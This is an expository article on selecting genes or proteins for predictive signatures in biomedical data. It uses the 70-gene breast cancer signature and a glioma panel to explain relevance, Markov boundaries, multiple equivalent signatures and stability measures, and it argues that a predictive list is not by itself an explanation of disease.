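# Selected Features as Explanations in High-Dimensional Biomedical Data

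## How a short list of features comes to be read as an explanation

Feature selection means keeping a few measured variables out of many and building a predictive model on those few. It is routine in medical research because a laboratory can now measure thousands of genes or proteins in one sample, while a study may have only a few hundred patients. A feature is any measured variable, such as the expression of a gene (how much RNA the cells make from it), the level of a protein in the blood, or an ordinary laboratory value. A set of molecular features selected because together they predict a diagnosis or an outcome is called a signature, or panel. Researchers build signatures to predict, but they often go on to present them as findings about the disease, and a signature that predicts well may explain the disease poorly.

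### Seventy genes from 25,000

A well-known case comes from breast cancer. Most women whose tumour has not reached the lymph nodes do fairly well after local treatment alone, yet in the 2000s guidelines led doctors to offer most of them chemotherapy. In January 2002 Laura van 't Veer and colleagues published a gene signature meant to identify the women at real risk. Days later, *Breast cancer prognosis* (2002), a news item in Genome Biology, reported that a panel of 70 genes could accurately predict which patients had a poor prognosis.

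Mook (2011), in a chapter of *Prognostic factors in breast cancer* co-written with van 't Veer, describes how the classifier was derived. The team measured about 25,000 genes in tumours from 78 women under 55. Of these, 34 had developed distant metastases within five years and 44 had stayed free of them for at least that long. About 5,000 genes showed significant expression, and 231 of those correlated significantly with the outcome. The team ranked the genes by the size of the correlation, as *Predictive gene lists for breast cancer prognosis* describes. According to *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data*, they then added genes from the top of the ranking in groups of five. The classifier performed best with 70 genes.

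That simple classifier compares each tumour with a template, the average expression of the 70 genes in the women who stayed well. If the correlation exceeds a threshold, the tumour is classed as good prognosis. The classifier placed 65 of the 78 women correctly. The team then moved the threshold to miss fewer of the dangerous tumours, after which the classifier missed 3 of the 34. It classified 17 of 19 further tumours correctly.

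Researchers selected the 70 genes solely by correlation with outcome and considered what the genes do only afterwards. *Breast Cancer Resistance Likelihood and Personalized Treatment Through Integrated Multiomics* sorts them by function: 15 for the cell cycle, 12 for the growth of blood vessels, 8 for invasion and metastasis, and so on, with 16 miscellaneous or unknown. A review, *How to Predict Metastasis in Luminal Breast Cancer?*, says it is unsurprising that the genes match the "hallmarks of cancer", the abilities that cells acquire as they turn malignant. *Learning causal networks with latent variables from multivariate information in genomic data* notes that the genes came from a "completely data-driven approach", then applies an algorithm for inferring causal networks to the 50 that have a known hallmark, so genes chosen by correlation became the basis for a causal account.

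### Why researchers want the list to be short

In high-dimensional data like these, the number of features, p, far exceeds the number of patients, n. Van 't Veer's team had some 25,000 genes and 78 patients. A linear model with one free coefficient per gene can match all 78 outcomes perfectly, and could do so just as well if the outcomes were shuffled among the patients. This is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in one dataset and fails on the next.

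Chance can also produce plausible-looking genes. If 5,000 genes had no connection with the outcome, we should still expect close to forty of them to show a correlation with it stronger than 0.3, positive or negative, in a sample of 78 patients.

*The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* (Haury, Gestraud and Vert, 2011) gives three reasons for wanting a short list. Fewer variables often mean less overfitting, the chosen genes may help explain the disease and suggest drug targets, and a short list makes for a cheap test. *Converting a breast cancer microarray signature into a high-throughput diagnostic test* (Glas, Floore and colleagues, 2006) demonstrates the third by moving a 70-gene signature from the original 25,000-probe array to a custom one with 1,900 probes. The first reason holds only in part, because although a model with 70 genes has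 fewer coefficients to fit, the search that selected those genes covered the whole array and can also overfit.

Selected features also appeal because they are easy to read. The other common way to shrink a dataset, feature extraction, blends the original variables into a few composite ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2017) point out in *Feature Selection* that these composites lose the variables' physical meaning, whereas selected features keep it, so a doctor can look up each gene by name. Developers of new panels still make this argument. *Clinical subgroup-stratified plasma proteomic signatures improve risk prediction for myocardial infarction* justifies choosing the smallest well-performing set of proteins as "enhancing both the interpretability and translational feasibility" of the models. Interpretability here means having few names to read, which is convenient but adds no evidence about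 why those proteins predict a heart attack.

### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

A filter scores every feature by how well it separates the groups, then discards the low scorers. The score may be a correlation, or a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two group averages by its uncertainty. The predictive model is used only afterwards. Filters are fast, but most score one feature at a time, so two genes that carry the same information both score high, and a gene that helps only in combination with another may score low. The 70 genes came largely from a filter, and the classifier was used to choose where to cut the ranking.

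A wrapper searches for a good subset of features by training the model on one subset, measuring how well it predicts, changing the subset and repeating. Testing every subset is infeasible, because p features have 2^p subsets, and 100 features already give about 10^30. Wrappers therefore test only some of them. Forward selection starts with no features and adds whichever one helps most at each step. Recursive feature elimination trains the model on all the features, removes those that contribute least, and retrains until the wanted number remains. *Endothelial cell senescence shapes T cell activity* used recursive feature elimination to select 20 blood proteins for distinguishing people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from controls.

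Embedded methods select while they train. The most familiar is the lasso, a regression that chooses its coefficients β so as to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼ βⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the outcome of patient i, xᵢⱼ is that patient's value for feature j (with all features on a common scale), and βⱼ is the weight of feature j in the prediction. The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets.

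The penalty produces exact zeros because it rises by λ for each unit a weight moves away from zero, however small the move. The error falls at a rate that depends on how strongly the feature correlates with whatever the rest of the model fails to predict. If that rate is below λ, moving the weight away from zero increases the sum of error and penalty, so the weight stays at exactly zero. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the weights instead. The square of a tiny number is far smaller than the number itself, so the first step away from zero adds almost no penalty and nearly every feature keeps some small weight.

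A larger lasso penalty λ gives a shorter list, and Haury and colleagues tuned λ until the list had the length they wanted. The lasso assesses each feature by what it explains beyond the others, so a gene that predicts well alone can drop out just because a similar gene is already in the model.

### How researchers check the model

A procedure set to select ten genes will return ten genes even from pure noise, so the result needs to be checked. Researchers choose the features and fit the model on training data, then check the result on validation data, which come from patients kept out of that work. In machine learning, "validation data" often means only the data used for tuning, and a separate test set provides the final measurement. External data come from other hospitals, periods or measuring equipment.

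A signature can be much less accurate on cases it was not trained on. *Breast cancer prognosis by combinatorial analysis of gene expression data* reports that the 70 genes classified the 78 training cases with 99% accuracy, but only 75% when cross-validated on the same cases. Accuracy was 85% on the 19 test cases, where a single patient changes the figure by five points or more. Follow-up studies can also include patients from the original study. The first large follow-up of the signature covered 295 tumours, but 61 of them came from women in the original study, and the researchers had to apply a stricter threshold to those 61 to offset the overfitting. A later study avoided this problem by using 302 patients from five European hospitals.

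Cross-validation uses every patient in a small dataset for both fitting and testing. In the ten-fold version, researchers divide the patients into ten parts, fit the model on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. Every step that uses the outcome, including feature selection, must be redone in each round without the held-out patients, as Haury and colleagues did in their comparison. If researchers instead select the features beforehand using all the patients, the held-out patients have already influenced the list and the score comes out too high. The 75% above is probably too high for this reason, since van 't Veer's team had picked the 70 genes using all 78 women.

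A resample is a new dataset drawn from the original one, either by bootstrap (drawing patients with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all) or by subsampling (drawing a smaller group without replacement). Repeating the selection on many resamples shows how much the list depends on which patients happened to be in the study, but the resamples cannot include kinds of patients that the study never recruited.

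The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a random case a higher score than a random control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Ten-Gene Transcriptomic Biomarker Panel for Glioma Classification and Prognosis* (Akgüller, Balcı and Cioca, 2026) describes a panel that separates glioblastoma, the most aggressive brain tumour, from slower-growing gliomas. Its AUROC was 0.990 on the training data, about 0.90 in cross-validation and 0.831 on 81 held-out tumours, of which 48 were glioblastomas and 33 were lower-grade. The held-out result means that the model scored the glioblastoma higher in about 83% of the 1,584 possible pairs of one glioblastoma and one lower-grade tumour. On two external Chinese cohorts, of 325 and 693 patients, the AUROC was 0.838 and 0.836. The model systematically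 overestimated the probability of glioblastoma in these cohorts, but this did not lower the AUROC, which measures only ranking.

### From ten genes to a story about the tumour

The glioma panel predicts well, better than many other panels. Akgüller and colleagues also interpret its ten genes biologically, as evidence of metabolic, inflammatory, blood-vessel-forming and tumour-suppressing processes. For example, *HK2* encodes an enzyme that fast-growing tumours use to break down sugar, and *CHI3L1* encodes a known marker of glioblastoma. They propose laboratory tests of drugs against the products of these two genes.

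Some of the paper's results fit poorly with this. The gene *MCUB* was missing from the Chinese data, so the researchers entered the same average value for all 1,018 patients. The gene therefore could not help distinguish between patients, yet performance did not suffer. Removing any one of the ten genes changed the AUROC by at most 0.012. The paper also gives two contradictory accounts of where the genes came from. In one, they are the top ten in a plain filter ranking. In the other, they come from a search through networks of co-expressed genes and outperform that top ten. The biological interpretation relies on the second account.

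The habit of reading a short list of features as an explanation is widespread. Meng, Li and colleagues (2026) put "risk factors" in the title of *Machine learning identifies proteomic risk factors across 23 diseases*, although the paper's central product is a classifier that sorts patients by the disease they have. The number of candidate features also keeps growing. Royer, Björnson and colleagues (2025) note in *Plasma Proteomics for Predicting Cardiovascular Disease* that one current platform measures up to 5,400 proteins.

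### Four claims in one list

A reader may take a list like this to support any of four claims. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and the following sections cover each required property in turn.

(a) The model uses these features. A reader can check this in the fitted model, where a lasso uses only the features with nonzero coefficients. Readers can still infer too much from this, because a model may do equally well without a gene it uses, as with *MCUB*.

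(b) These features are associated with the disease. This requires that the association hold in new patients and not result from how the study collected its samples or chose its comparison group. *Identification of a 10-protein plasma signature for preclinical gout risk* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten blood proteins as marking a "susceptibility state" for gout. Women made up 26% of the people who later developed gout and 66% of those who did not, so a protein that merely differs between the sexes would help the classifier. The researchers adjusted the finished risk score for age and sex, but they built the model from protein levels alone. The adjustment therefore supports the score as a whole more than it supports each protein on the list.

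(c) The third claim is that these features matter and no others do. Accuracy cannot establish this because it doesn't measure the relevance of the features left out. Van 't Veer's team stopped at 70 genes because the classifier did best with that number, which doesn't show that the 71st gene is irrelevant to metastasis. Supporting the claim would require repeating the selection and comparing the chosen list with rival lists and random ones. Akgüller and colleagues do not make this claim, and they advise readers to treat their panel as one of a class of equally useful sets.

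(d) Changing these features would change the disease. This claim needs evidence from an intervention, or from a study design that can stand in for one. High *HK2* might drive a glioma's growth or be a by-product of whatever does. Akgüller and colleagues think it most likely that their panel mainly reflects gene activity associated with mutations in *IDH*, a gene central to the modern classification of gliomas. If so, a drug that lowered *HK2* could have little effect on the tumour. The panel would predict equally well in either case, so a higher AUROC would not help to determine whether *HK2* drives growth.

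## Relevance, redundancy and whether the best small set is unique

Van 't Veer's team found 231 genes that correlated significantly with the outcome and put 70 of them in the classifier. By the same test, the other 161 also carried information about metastasis. Leaving them out may not harm prediction, because the 70 genes can already contain whatever information the rest would add. The omission matters more if someone reads the list as an account of the disease. To interpret it, we need to distinguish a gene with no information from a gene whose information other genes also supply.

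### Strong relevance, weak relevance and redundancy

The distinction depends on conditional independence. An outcome T is independent of a feature X given a set of features Z, written T ⊥ X | Z, if learning X does not change the probability of T for a patient whose values of Z we already know. For example, a patient's weight in pounds helps predict their risk of diabetes, but it adds no information if we already know their weight in kilograms.

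Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, sorted features into three classes according to what an ideal classifier, one built with full knowledge of the true probabilities, could gain from them. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, restate the classes in terms of conditional independence:

- X is strongly relevant if T depends on X even given all the other measured features. X then holds information that nothing else in the dataset supplies.
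- X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but T depends on X given some subset of the other features. The subset may be empty, in which case X is informative on its own.
- X is irrelevant if T is independent of X given every subset of the other features.

A feature is redundant given a set of features Z if it is informative in some other setting but adds nothing once we know Z. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one feature that separates two classes and a second that closely tracks it. Either feature can be called redundant given the other, depending on which we start with.

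Relevance also depends on what else the laboratory measured. If a new version of an array adds a second, identical probe for a gene, a strongly relevant measurement of that gene becomes weakly relevant, even though the disease has not changed.

### The smallest best set and the full set of informative features

Feature selection can mean finding the smallest set that predicts best, or finding every feature that carries information, whether strongly or weakly relevant. Kohavi and John aimed for accuracy and warned that this is not the same as finding the relevant features.

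A method designed to find the smallest set of features that predicts well will drop informative features that are redundant. If gene B repeats the information in gene A, including both makes the list longer without improving the prediction, so a successful method leaves one out. The lasso works this way, so a gene's absence from its list is poor evidence that the gene is unrelated to the disease.

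Limited data give a further reason to drop features. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, work out the cost for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed data. Suppose k of F features contain all the available information. Fitting all F instead of those k raises the expected squared error by about

σ²(F − k)/n

where σ² is the variance that no feature can explain and n is the number of patients (the approximation needs n to be much larger than F). Each unnecessary coefficient thus costs about σ²/n, because the model has to estimate it from noisy data.

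Useful features also add estimation error. Suppose a gene has unit variance, is uncorrelated with the others and has a true weight β. Omitting it adds β² to the expected squared prediction error, while including it adds about σ²/n. With 78 patients and σ² = 1, the model predicts better on average without any gene whose weight is below about 0.11. A well-tuned selection method should leave such a gene out even though it is strongly relevant. With 7,800 patients the threshold falls to about 0.011, so the best list for prediction gets longer as the number of patients grows.

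The best set of features also depends on the type of model. Kohavi and John give an example with three yes-or-no features, where the outcome is "yes" when X3 is "yes" or when X1 and X2 both are. All three features are strongly relevant. But a model that can only join conditions with "and" does best using X3 alone, which is right in seven of the eight equally likely cases. Adding either of the other features lowers its accuracy.

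They also describe how an algorithm that looks for the fewest features that perfectly separate the training cases can fail. Given medical records that include each patient's social security number, it selects only that number, since no two patients share one, and the resulting model is useless for new patients.

Methods designed to find every informative feature have the opposite fault. Relief, which Kohavi and John discuss, scores a feature by comparing each case with its nearest neighbours in the same class and in the other class. It keeps redundant features, and since many features in real data correlate with the outcome, the list can be long. A long list is a nuisance for a diagnostic test but less of one for a biologist looking for genes to study.

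### Three small examples

Suppose gene B is an exact copy of gene A in the data, high and low in the same patients. A classifier that predicts illness when A is high and health when A is low is right for 90% of patients. Using B instead, or both genes, gives the same accuracy. Neither gene is strongly relevant, because we can delete either one without losing accuracy. But a selection method that kept only strongly relevant features would delete both and lose the information they carry about the disease.

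The choice between A and B is arbitrary. The lasso penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, so a weight of 1 on A alone, 1 on B alone, or 0.5 on each gives the same penalty and predictions. The order of the columns may determine which of these the software returns. Ridge regression splits the weight equally because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a 1 and a 0. This shows that both genes are informative but does not shorten the list.

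**Two genes that work only together.** Now suppose A and B vary independently, each is high in half of the patients, and the disease occurs exactly when one is high and the other is low (an exclusive-or rule). A classifier using either gene alone is right 50% of the time, while one using both is always right. Both genes are strongly relevant, but a filter that scores genes singly rejects them, and forward selection does no better because neither gene helps at the first step.

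Kohavi and John use a version with five features. The outcome is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2. X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. X1 is strongly relevant. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, since each can replace the other. X3 and X5 are irrelevant. But none of the five correlates with the outcome on its own, so scoring features one at a time cannot distinguish the indispensable X1 from the irrelevant X5.

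**A suppressor.** Let the outcome be a signal S, and let the laboratory measure

X1 = S + N and X2 = N

where N is noise unrelated to S. Then S = X1 − X2, and the best linear model gives X1 a weight of +1 and X2 a weight of −1. If S and N have equal variance, X1 alone explains half of the variance in the outcome and X2 alone explains none, while the two together explain all of it. Statisticians call X2 a suppressor, because it removes unwanted variation from another feature.

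Suppose X1 is the level of a protein that rises with both the disease and the amount of fluid in the sample, and X2 measures only the amount of fluid. X2 is strongly relevant and belongs in the model, where it has a negative weight because it corrects X1 for fluid. A reader who interpreted the weights biologically would conclude that X2 protects against the disease, although patients with high X2 are as likely to have the disease as everyone else.

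### The Markov boundary

The concept of a Markov boundary makes the idea of a best small set precise. A set of features M is a Markov blanket of the outcome T if T is independent of all the remaining features given M. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket that would stop being one if any feature were removed. It need not be the smallest Markov blanket, so two boundaries of the same outcome can contain different numbers of features.

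In the exclusive-or example the boundary is {A, B}, and in the suppressor example it is {X1, X2}. The copied-gene example has two boundaries, {A} and {B}.

Under standard assumptions, the boundary consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects in a causal diagram. The suppressor N belongs to the last group because it is a second cause of X1.

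Uniqueness depends on a rule called the intersection property. In the notation above, with A, B and Z as sets of features, the rule is

if T ⊥ A | (B, Z) and T ⊥ B | (A, Z), then T ⊥ (A, B) | Z.

In words, if A adds nothing once we know B, and B adds nothing once we know A, then neither adds anything. This rule does not always hold, but where it does, there can be only one Markov boundary. To see why, suppose there were two, M1 and M2, and let Z be the features they share. Given either boundary, the features found only in the other add nothing. By the intersection property, neither group of unshared features adds anything to Z, so Z is a Markov blanket. Since nothing can be removed from a boundary without it ceasing to be a blanket, M1 and M2 must both equal Z.

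*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys conditions that guarantee the rule. The best known is that the probability density is positive everywhere, so no combination of values is impossible. Data from a multivariate normal distribution satisfy the rule if no variable is an exact linear combination of others. Wan and colleagues prove uniqueness directly, for predictions that minimise squared error. They assume positive density and a causal diagram that accounts for every independence in the data, a condition called faithfulness. They also assume that each feature in the boundary affects the average outcome.

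Positive density is sufficient for the intersection property but not necessary. A weaker condition, the Gács–Körner criterion, applies to discrete features. It uses a graph with the possible values of A on one side, those of B on the other, and a line between any two values that can occur in the same patient. If the lines connect all the values into a single piece, the intersection property holds for that pair.

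For the copied gene, the drawing has two separate pieces, one where both genes are high and one where both are low. Given either A or B, the other adds nothing, yet the pair is 90% accurate, so the property fails. Recruiting more patients does not help, because only patients with one gene high and the other low could show which gene matters, and there are none.

When there are several boundaries, the features they have in common may be easier to establish than the boundaries themselves. Tran (2026), in *Recovering the Reduct Family and the Core from Random Samples*, studies the case in which the features fully determine the outcome. The strongly relevant features are then exactly those that belong to every Markov boundary, a group Tran calls the core. A small table from the paper shows how this works:

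| Case | a1 | a2 | a3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cases 1 and 4 differ only in a1 and have different outcomes, so every sufficient set must contain a1. Cases 4 and 5 also have different outcomes, but they agree on a1 and differ in a2 and a3, so a sufficient set also needs one of those two. The boundaries, or minimal sufficient sets, are therefore {a1, a2} and {a1, a3}, and the core they share is {a1}. Tran proves that finding the core never takes more data than finding all the boundaries and can take far less. A feature in the core of a sample is never a false positive, because later cases cannot undo a contrast like the one between cases 1 and 4.

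Little of this reassurance applies to genomics. Two patients with the same measurements can have different outcomes, which the theory rules out. In a dataset with thousands of continuous measurements, we will not find two patients who differ in just one. The core can also be empty, as it is for the copied gene.

### Near copies and small samples

Real measurements contain noise, so exact copies are unusual. Suppose instead that B differs from A in a random 1% of patients and that the disease depends only on A. Every combination of values now occurs, so the Markov boundary is unique. It is {A}. Predictions from A are correct for 90% of patients, compared with 89.2% for predictions from B.

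A unique answer exists, but a study can easily be too small to find it, because genes A and B differ in only 1% of patients. A study of 78 patients, the size of van 't Veer's, has a 46% chance of including none of these patients, in which case A and B are identical in the data. With 300 patients the chance is still about 5%, and most studies of that size would include only a few of them.

In this version, B is informative but belongs to no boundary. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos propose terms that distinguish this case from that of an exact copy. They call a feature indispensable if it belongs to every best set, which matches strong relevance, and they divide weakly relevant features into two kinds. Replaceable features belong to some best sets but not others, as A and B do when they are exact copies. They use "redundant" more strictly than usual, for weakly relevant features that belong to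 no best set. The older term "weakly relevant" covers both kinds, which makes it easy to dismiss a gene that some best set contains.

### Hundreds of equivalent signatures

How often real data contain replaceable genes is an empirical question. By 2010 researchers knew that different methods, or different samples of patients, produced different signatures with about the same accuracy. Some researchers blamed small samples alone and expected the problem to disappear once studies had thousands of patients.

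Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, disputed this. They proved that the signatures which predict as well as possible and contain no superfluous genes are exactly the Markov boundaries of the outcome. They also constructed a case with three genes in which both {A, C} and {B, C} are Markov boundaries, however much data we collect. In this case A and B carry the same information about the outcome, although each has three levels and neither determines the other. This can happen if, for example, only the top level of A affects the risk, B is at its top level in the same patients, and the two genes vary independently in the other patients.

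Their algorithm, TIE*, searches for all the boundaries. It works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary method that finds one Markov boundary.
2. Delete some of that boundary's features from the dataset and run the method again.
3. Keep the new set if it predicts as well as the first one.
4. Repeat with other deletions, including features from the newly found sets, until there are none left to try.

In the three-gene case, the first run might return {A, C}. Deleting A leads to {B, C}, which predicts equally well, so the algorithm keeps it. Deleting C leads to a set that predicts worse, so the algorithm discards it.

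Statnikov and Aliferis tested TIE* on simulated data from a network they built to have 72 optimal signatures of five variables each. One variable appeared in all of them, and the other four places had two, three, three and four interchangeable candidates. TIE* found all 72, both with 30 variables in the dataset and with 1,000. A simpler approach, which deletes every variable in the first signature before searching again, found only one, because it deleted the variable shared by all the signatures. Methods that repeat the selection on resampled data missed many signatures or added redundant variables to them.

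To test the role of sample size, Statnikov and Aliferis next fitted a network model to real gene-expression data and drew datasets of 300 to 30,000 samples from the model. The number of signatures fell at first as sample size grew, which suggests that small samples produce some of the multiplicity. From 4,500 samples onwards, the number stopped falling and stayed between 160 and 644, or between 53 and 279 counting only signatures that do not contain another signature on the list. They infer that part of the multiplicity comes from how genes relate to each other. This inference depends on the accuracy of the fitted network, since an error in the model could make genes equivalent that are not equivalent in real tissue.

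For real data, they used six pairs of cancer datasets covering diagnosis and prognosis. They found signatures in one dataset of each pair and tested them in the other, which came from a different laboratory or a different type of array. In five of the six pairs, the AUROC of the TIE* signatures did not differ significantly from the best average AUROC of any compared method. In the sixth, it was lower by less than 0.009. Accuracy estimates for the other methods were too high by 0.02 to 0.03 on average, while those for TIE* were barely too high. The equivalent signatures therefore remained predictive in new patients and were not just products of overfitting. They also shared many genes, so they were more like variants of one signature than unrelated lists.

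Nobody knows the true boundaries in these real datasets. Statnikov and Aliferis list nine possible causes of multiplicity, several of which have little to do with biology. Arrays can carry several probes for the same gene, processing can inflate the correlations between genes, and noise can affect neighbouring spots on a chip together. A study may also have missed the variable that matters, leaving several imperfect stand-ins for it.

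Later papers tested TIE* and applied it to biomedical data. In *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) compared it with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 datasets from various fields. They describe data with several boundaries as common in practice. *Causal graph-based analysis of genome-wide association data in rheumatoid arthritis* applies TIE* to genetic variants. *Expanding the Understanding of Biases in Development of Clinical-Grade Molecular Signatures* applies it to respiratory viral infections, on the grounds that a single signature may miss genes involved in the mechanism.

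Borboudakis and Tsamardinos found much less multiplicity in 11 datasets with at least 1,000 samples and fewer than 1,000 features. They searched for equivalent sets with TIE* and a faster algorithm of their own. Seven datasets had a single solution. In the other four, their own algorithm found between one and 19 additional solutions, which differed little from the first. For example, all 20 solutions for a set of medical scans shared 212 features. When they used only part of the data, the number of solutions usually rose, often into the millions.

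These results suggest that small samples cause most of the multiplicity. But the 11 datasets cover subjects such as crime rates, blog traffic and indoor positioning, and all have more samples than features. Genes in the same cell regulate one another and may well be more interchangeable than the features in these datasets. A typical genomic study also has far fewer samples, so even if its best set is unique in principle, we should expect a very large number of sets to fit the data.

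### The argument that the best small set is the explanation

Papers seldom spell out the step from a good signature to an explanation. Written in full, it would go something like this:

1. The selected features predict as well as all the measured features together.
2. We cannot remove any of them without predicting worse.
3. No other set has both of these properties.
4. If only one set has both properties, the disease depends on the features in it and on no others.
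5. Therefore the selected features explain the disease.

Most studies offer cross-validated accuracy as evidence that the selected features are sufficient, but this shows only that the set did best among those the researchers tried. Wan and colleagues tested how well algorithms recover the true Markov boundary, using 3,450 synthetic datasets of 1,000 samples each. Using the true boundary instead of all the features cut the median prediction error by 35% for ridge regression, but by only 2% for the lasso, which already selects features. With 200 features, an established algorithm called HITON-MB recovered less than half of the boundary on average. Another, GES, completed 9.4% of its runs with 80 features and none with 100. Genomic studies usually have more features and fewer samples than these datasets.

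Researchers can more easily check whether every selected feature is necessary, by removing each one and refitting the model. The ten-gene glioma panel does poorly on this test, since removing any one gene barely changed its AUROC.

Uniqueness is the weakest part of the argument. The multiplicity results count against it, and Wan and colleagues also found many sets other than the true boundary that predicted better than the full set of features. Real measurements always contain some noise, which makes every combination of values possible and the boundary unique, but the noise may then determine which gene is in the boundary. Suppose a disease depends on some process that two genes track equally well, and the array measures gene A without error and gene B with an error in 1% of patients. The unique boundary is {A} only because A has the better probe, even though B might be the gene through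 which the process does its damage.

Even a unique set would not justify the last step. The suppressor belongs to the only Markov boundary in its example and has no relation to the disease. Nor does the step work for features outside the set, because a copied gene or a close correlate is redundant only given the genes already chosen. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos make this point about medical risk factors: if several sets predict an event equally well, it is misleading to report one and call the rest superfluous. (Whether the features in a boundary are causes raises further problems, which need evidence of another kind.)

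If the first two premises hold, we can still conclude that the selected features are enough to predict the outcome, and that a doctor who has measured them gains nothing from measuring the others. A laboratory test requires no more than this. Having several equivalent sets is even an advantage here, because the developer can choose the cheapest.

### Naming the group instead of the gene

Defenders of the biological reading can reasonably reply that different signatures may reflect the same biology, because correlated genes often take part in the same process. For example, two signatures may each contain a different cell-division gene. On this view, the explanation should name the group of correlated genes rather than the individual gene.

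He and Yu (2010), in *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery*, review methods that select groups of related features. The researcher forms the groups, replaces each with a single value, such as its mean or its first principal component (the weighted combination that varies most between patients), and then selects among them. The groups can come from existing knowledge, such as a database of biological pathways, or from the data, by clustering genes whose expression rises and falls together.

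Grouping works perfectly for the copied gene, because A and B form one strongly relevant group and there is no longer an arbitrary choice between them. Grouping also makes sense when several genes are independent noisy readings of one hidden process. Each gene then adds a little information to the others, since combining them averages out their errors, so the Markov boundary contains all of them. A short list would leave most of them out only because the study was too small to benefit from including them, and naming the process describes the finding better than naming the two or three genes the method happened to keep.

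Correlated features are not always interchangeable, however. In the suppressor example, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.71, high enough for many clustering methods to group them. Their average explains only 20% of the variance in the outcome, against 50% for X1 alone and 100% for the two with opposite weights. Prediction there depends on the difference between the two features, which averaging hides. Features can also replace each other without being alike, and clustering by correlation would miss two such cases. He and Yu note that several uncorrelated sets of true markers may exist, and Borboudakis and Tsamardinos allow for solutions in which two features together replace a single one.

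Each way of forming groups also has a weakness. He and Yu point out that pathway databases may group unrelated genes, because many of the interactions they record are predictions of doubtful reliability. Groups found by clustering are hard to interpret and to validate biologically. Forty genes that rise and fall together may share a regulator, or they may all be active in a cell type that was more common in some samples than in others. The name a researcher gives such a group is a further hypothesis that the signature's accuracy does not test.

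## Whether the same features are selected again

If many sets of genes predict about equally well, the set that a study reports may depend on which patients took part. Researchers can test this by repeating the selection on other samples of patients and measuring how closely the lists agree, which is called stability. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) write in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* that if a tiny change in the data leads to a very different list, perhaps we should not trust the list to reflect the underlying mechanism.

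### Measuring the agreement between lists

Nogueira and colleagues found at least 15 measures of stability in the literature, enough for a researcher to drift towards whichever one flatters a favoured method. They ask five things of a measure:

1. It works for any collection of lists, including lists of different lengths.
2. It falls whenever the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
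3. Its upper and lower limits do not depend on how many features the study measured or selected.
4. It reaches its maximum when all the lists are identical, and only then.
5. Its expected value is the same, conveniently zero, whenever the lists are random.

None of the 15 measures had all five properties. The Jaccard index, for example, divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either, but it does not correct for chance. Kuncheva's measure does, but it requires lists of equal length, so it cannot be used with the lasso.

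Their own measure starts from a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each run of the selection and a column for each feature. A one means that the run selected the feature. If a share p_f of the M runs selected feature f, the variance of its column is

s_f² = M/(M − 1) × p_f(1 − p_f)

This is zero for a feature that every run selects or every run ignores, and largest for one that half of the runs select. With d measured features and an average of k selected, the stability is

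Φ = 1 − [(1/d) Σ_f s_f²] / [(k/d)(1 − k/d)]

The denominator is the average variance expected if each run picked its features at random. Identical lists therefore score 1, random lists score about 0, and lists that agree less than random ones score slightly below 0. *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, by the same researchers, reduces the calculation to a few lines of code. The code needs only the table of ones and zeros, so a study could publish that table without releasing any patient's data.

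Suppose five resamples each select four features, two that are the same every time and two that are new each time. The two features selected every time have zero variance. Each of the ten features selected once has p_f = 0.2 and a variance of 5/4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the variances add up to 2. If the study measured 100 features, the average variance is 0.02, the denominator is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, and the stability is 0.48. If it measured 12 features, the average variance is 0.167, the denominator is 0.222, and the stability is 0.25.

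The Jaccard index is 0.33 in both cases, because any two lists share two of the six features that appear in either. But sharing two features means much less when there are only 12 to choose from, since two random lists of four would share 1.33 features on average, compared with 0.16 when there are 100. For lists of equal length, the formula amounts to subtracting this chance overlap from both the observed overlap and the largest possible overlap, then dividing the first result by the second. With 12 features, that gives (2 − 1.33)/(4 − 1.33) = 0.25.

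Without this correction, longer lists look more stable just because they cover more of the dataset. For example, a procedure that picks nine of ten genes at random will produce very similar lists every time.

Bulinski (2024), in *Stability properties of feature selection measures*, proves that the measure can violate the second property, because its denominator changes with the length of the lists. In the example with 100 features, if the procedure stops selecting the two constant features and one of the two changing ones, no column becomes more variable and five become less variable, yet the stability drops from 0.48 to about zero. The drop is reasonable, since the lists no longer share any features, but it means that comparing variances alone can mislead when lists differ in length.

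Nogueira and colleagues also show that their measure equals Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much several doctors agree when they sort the same patients into categories. Each run corresponds to a doctor and each feature to a patient. They borrow a scale used for kappa, on which a value below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent. These cut-offs are conventions for describing agreement and don't indicate whether the selected features are the right ones.

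The link with kappa also gives confidence intervals for stability, which narrow as the number of runs grows. A thousand resamples of the same 78 patients would give a very narrow interval, but it would reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of runs. Stability might be quite different in another 78 patients.

### The 70 genes, selected again

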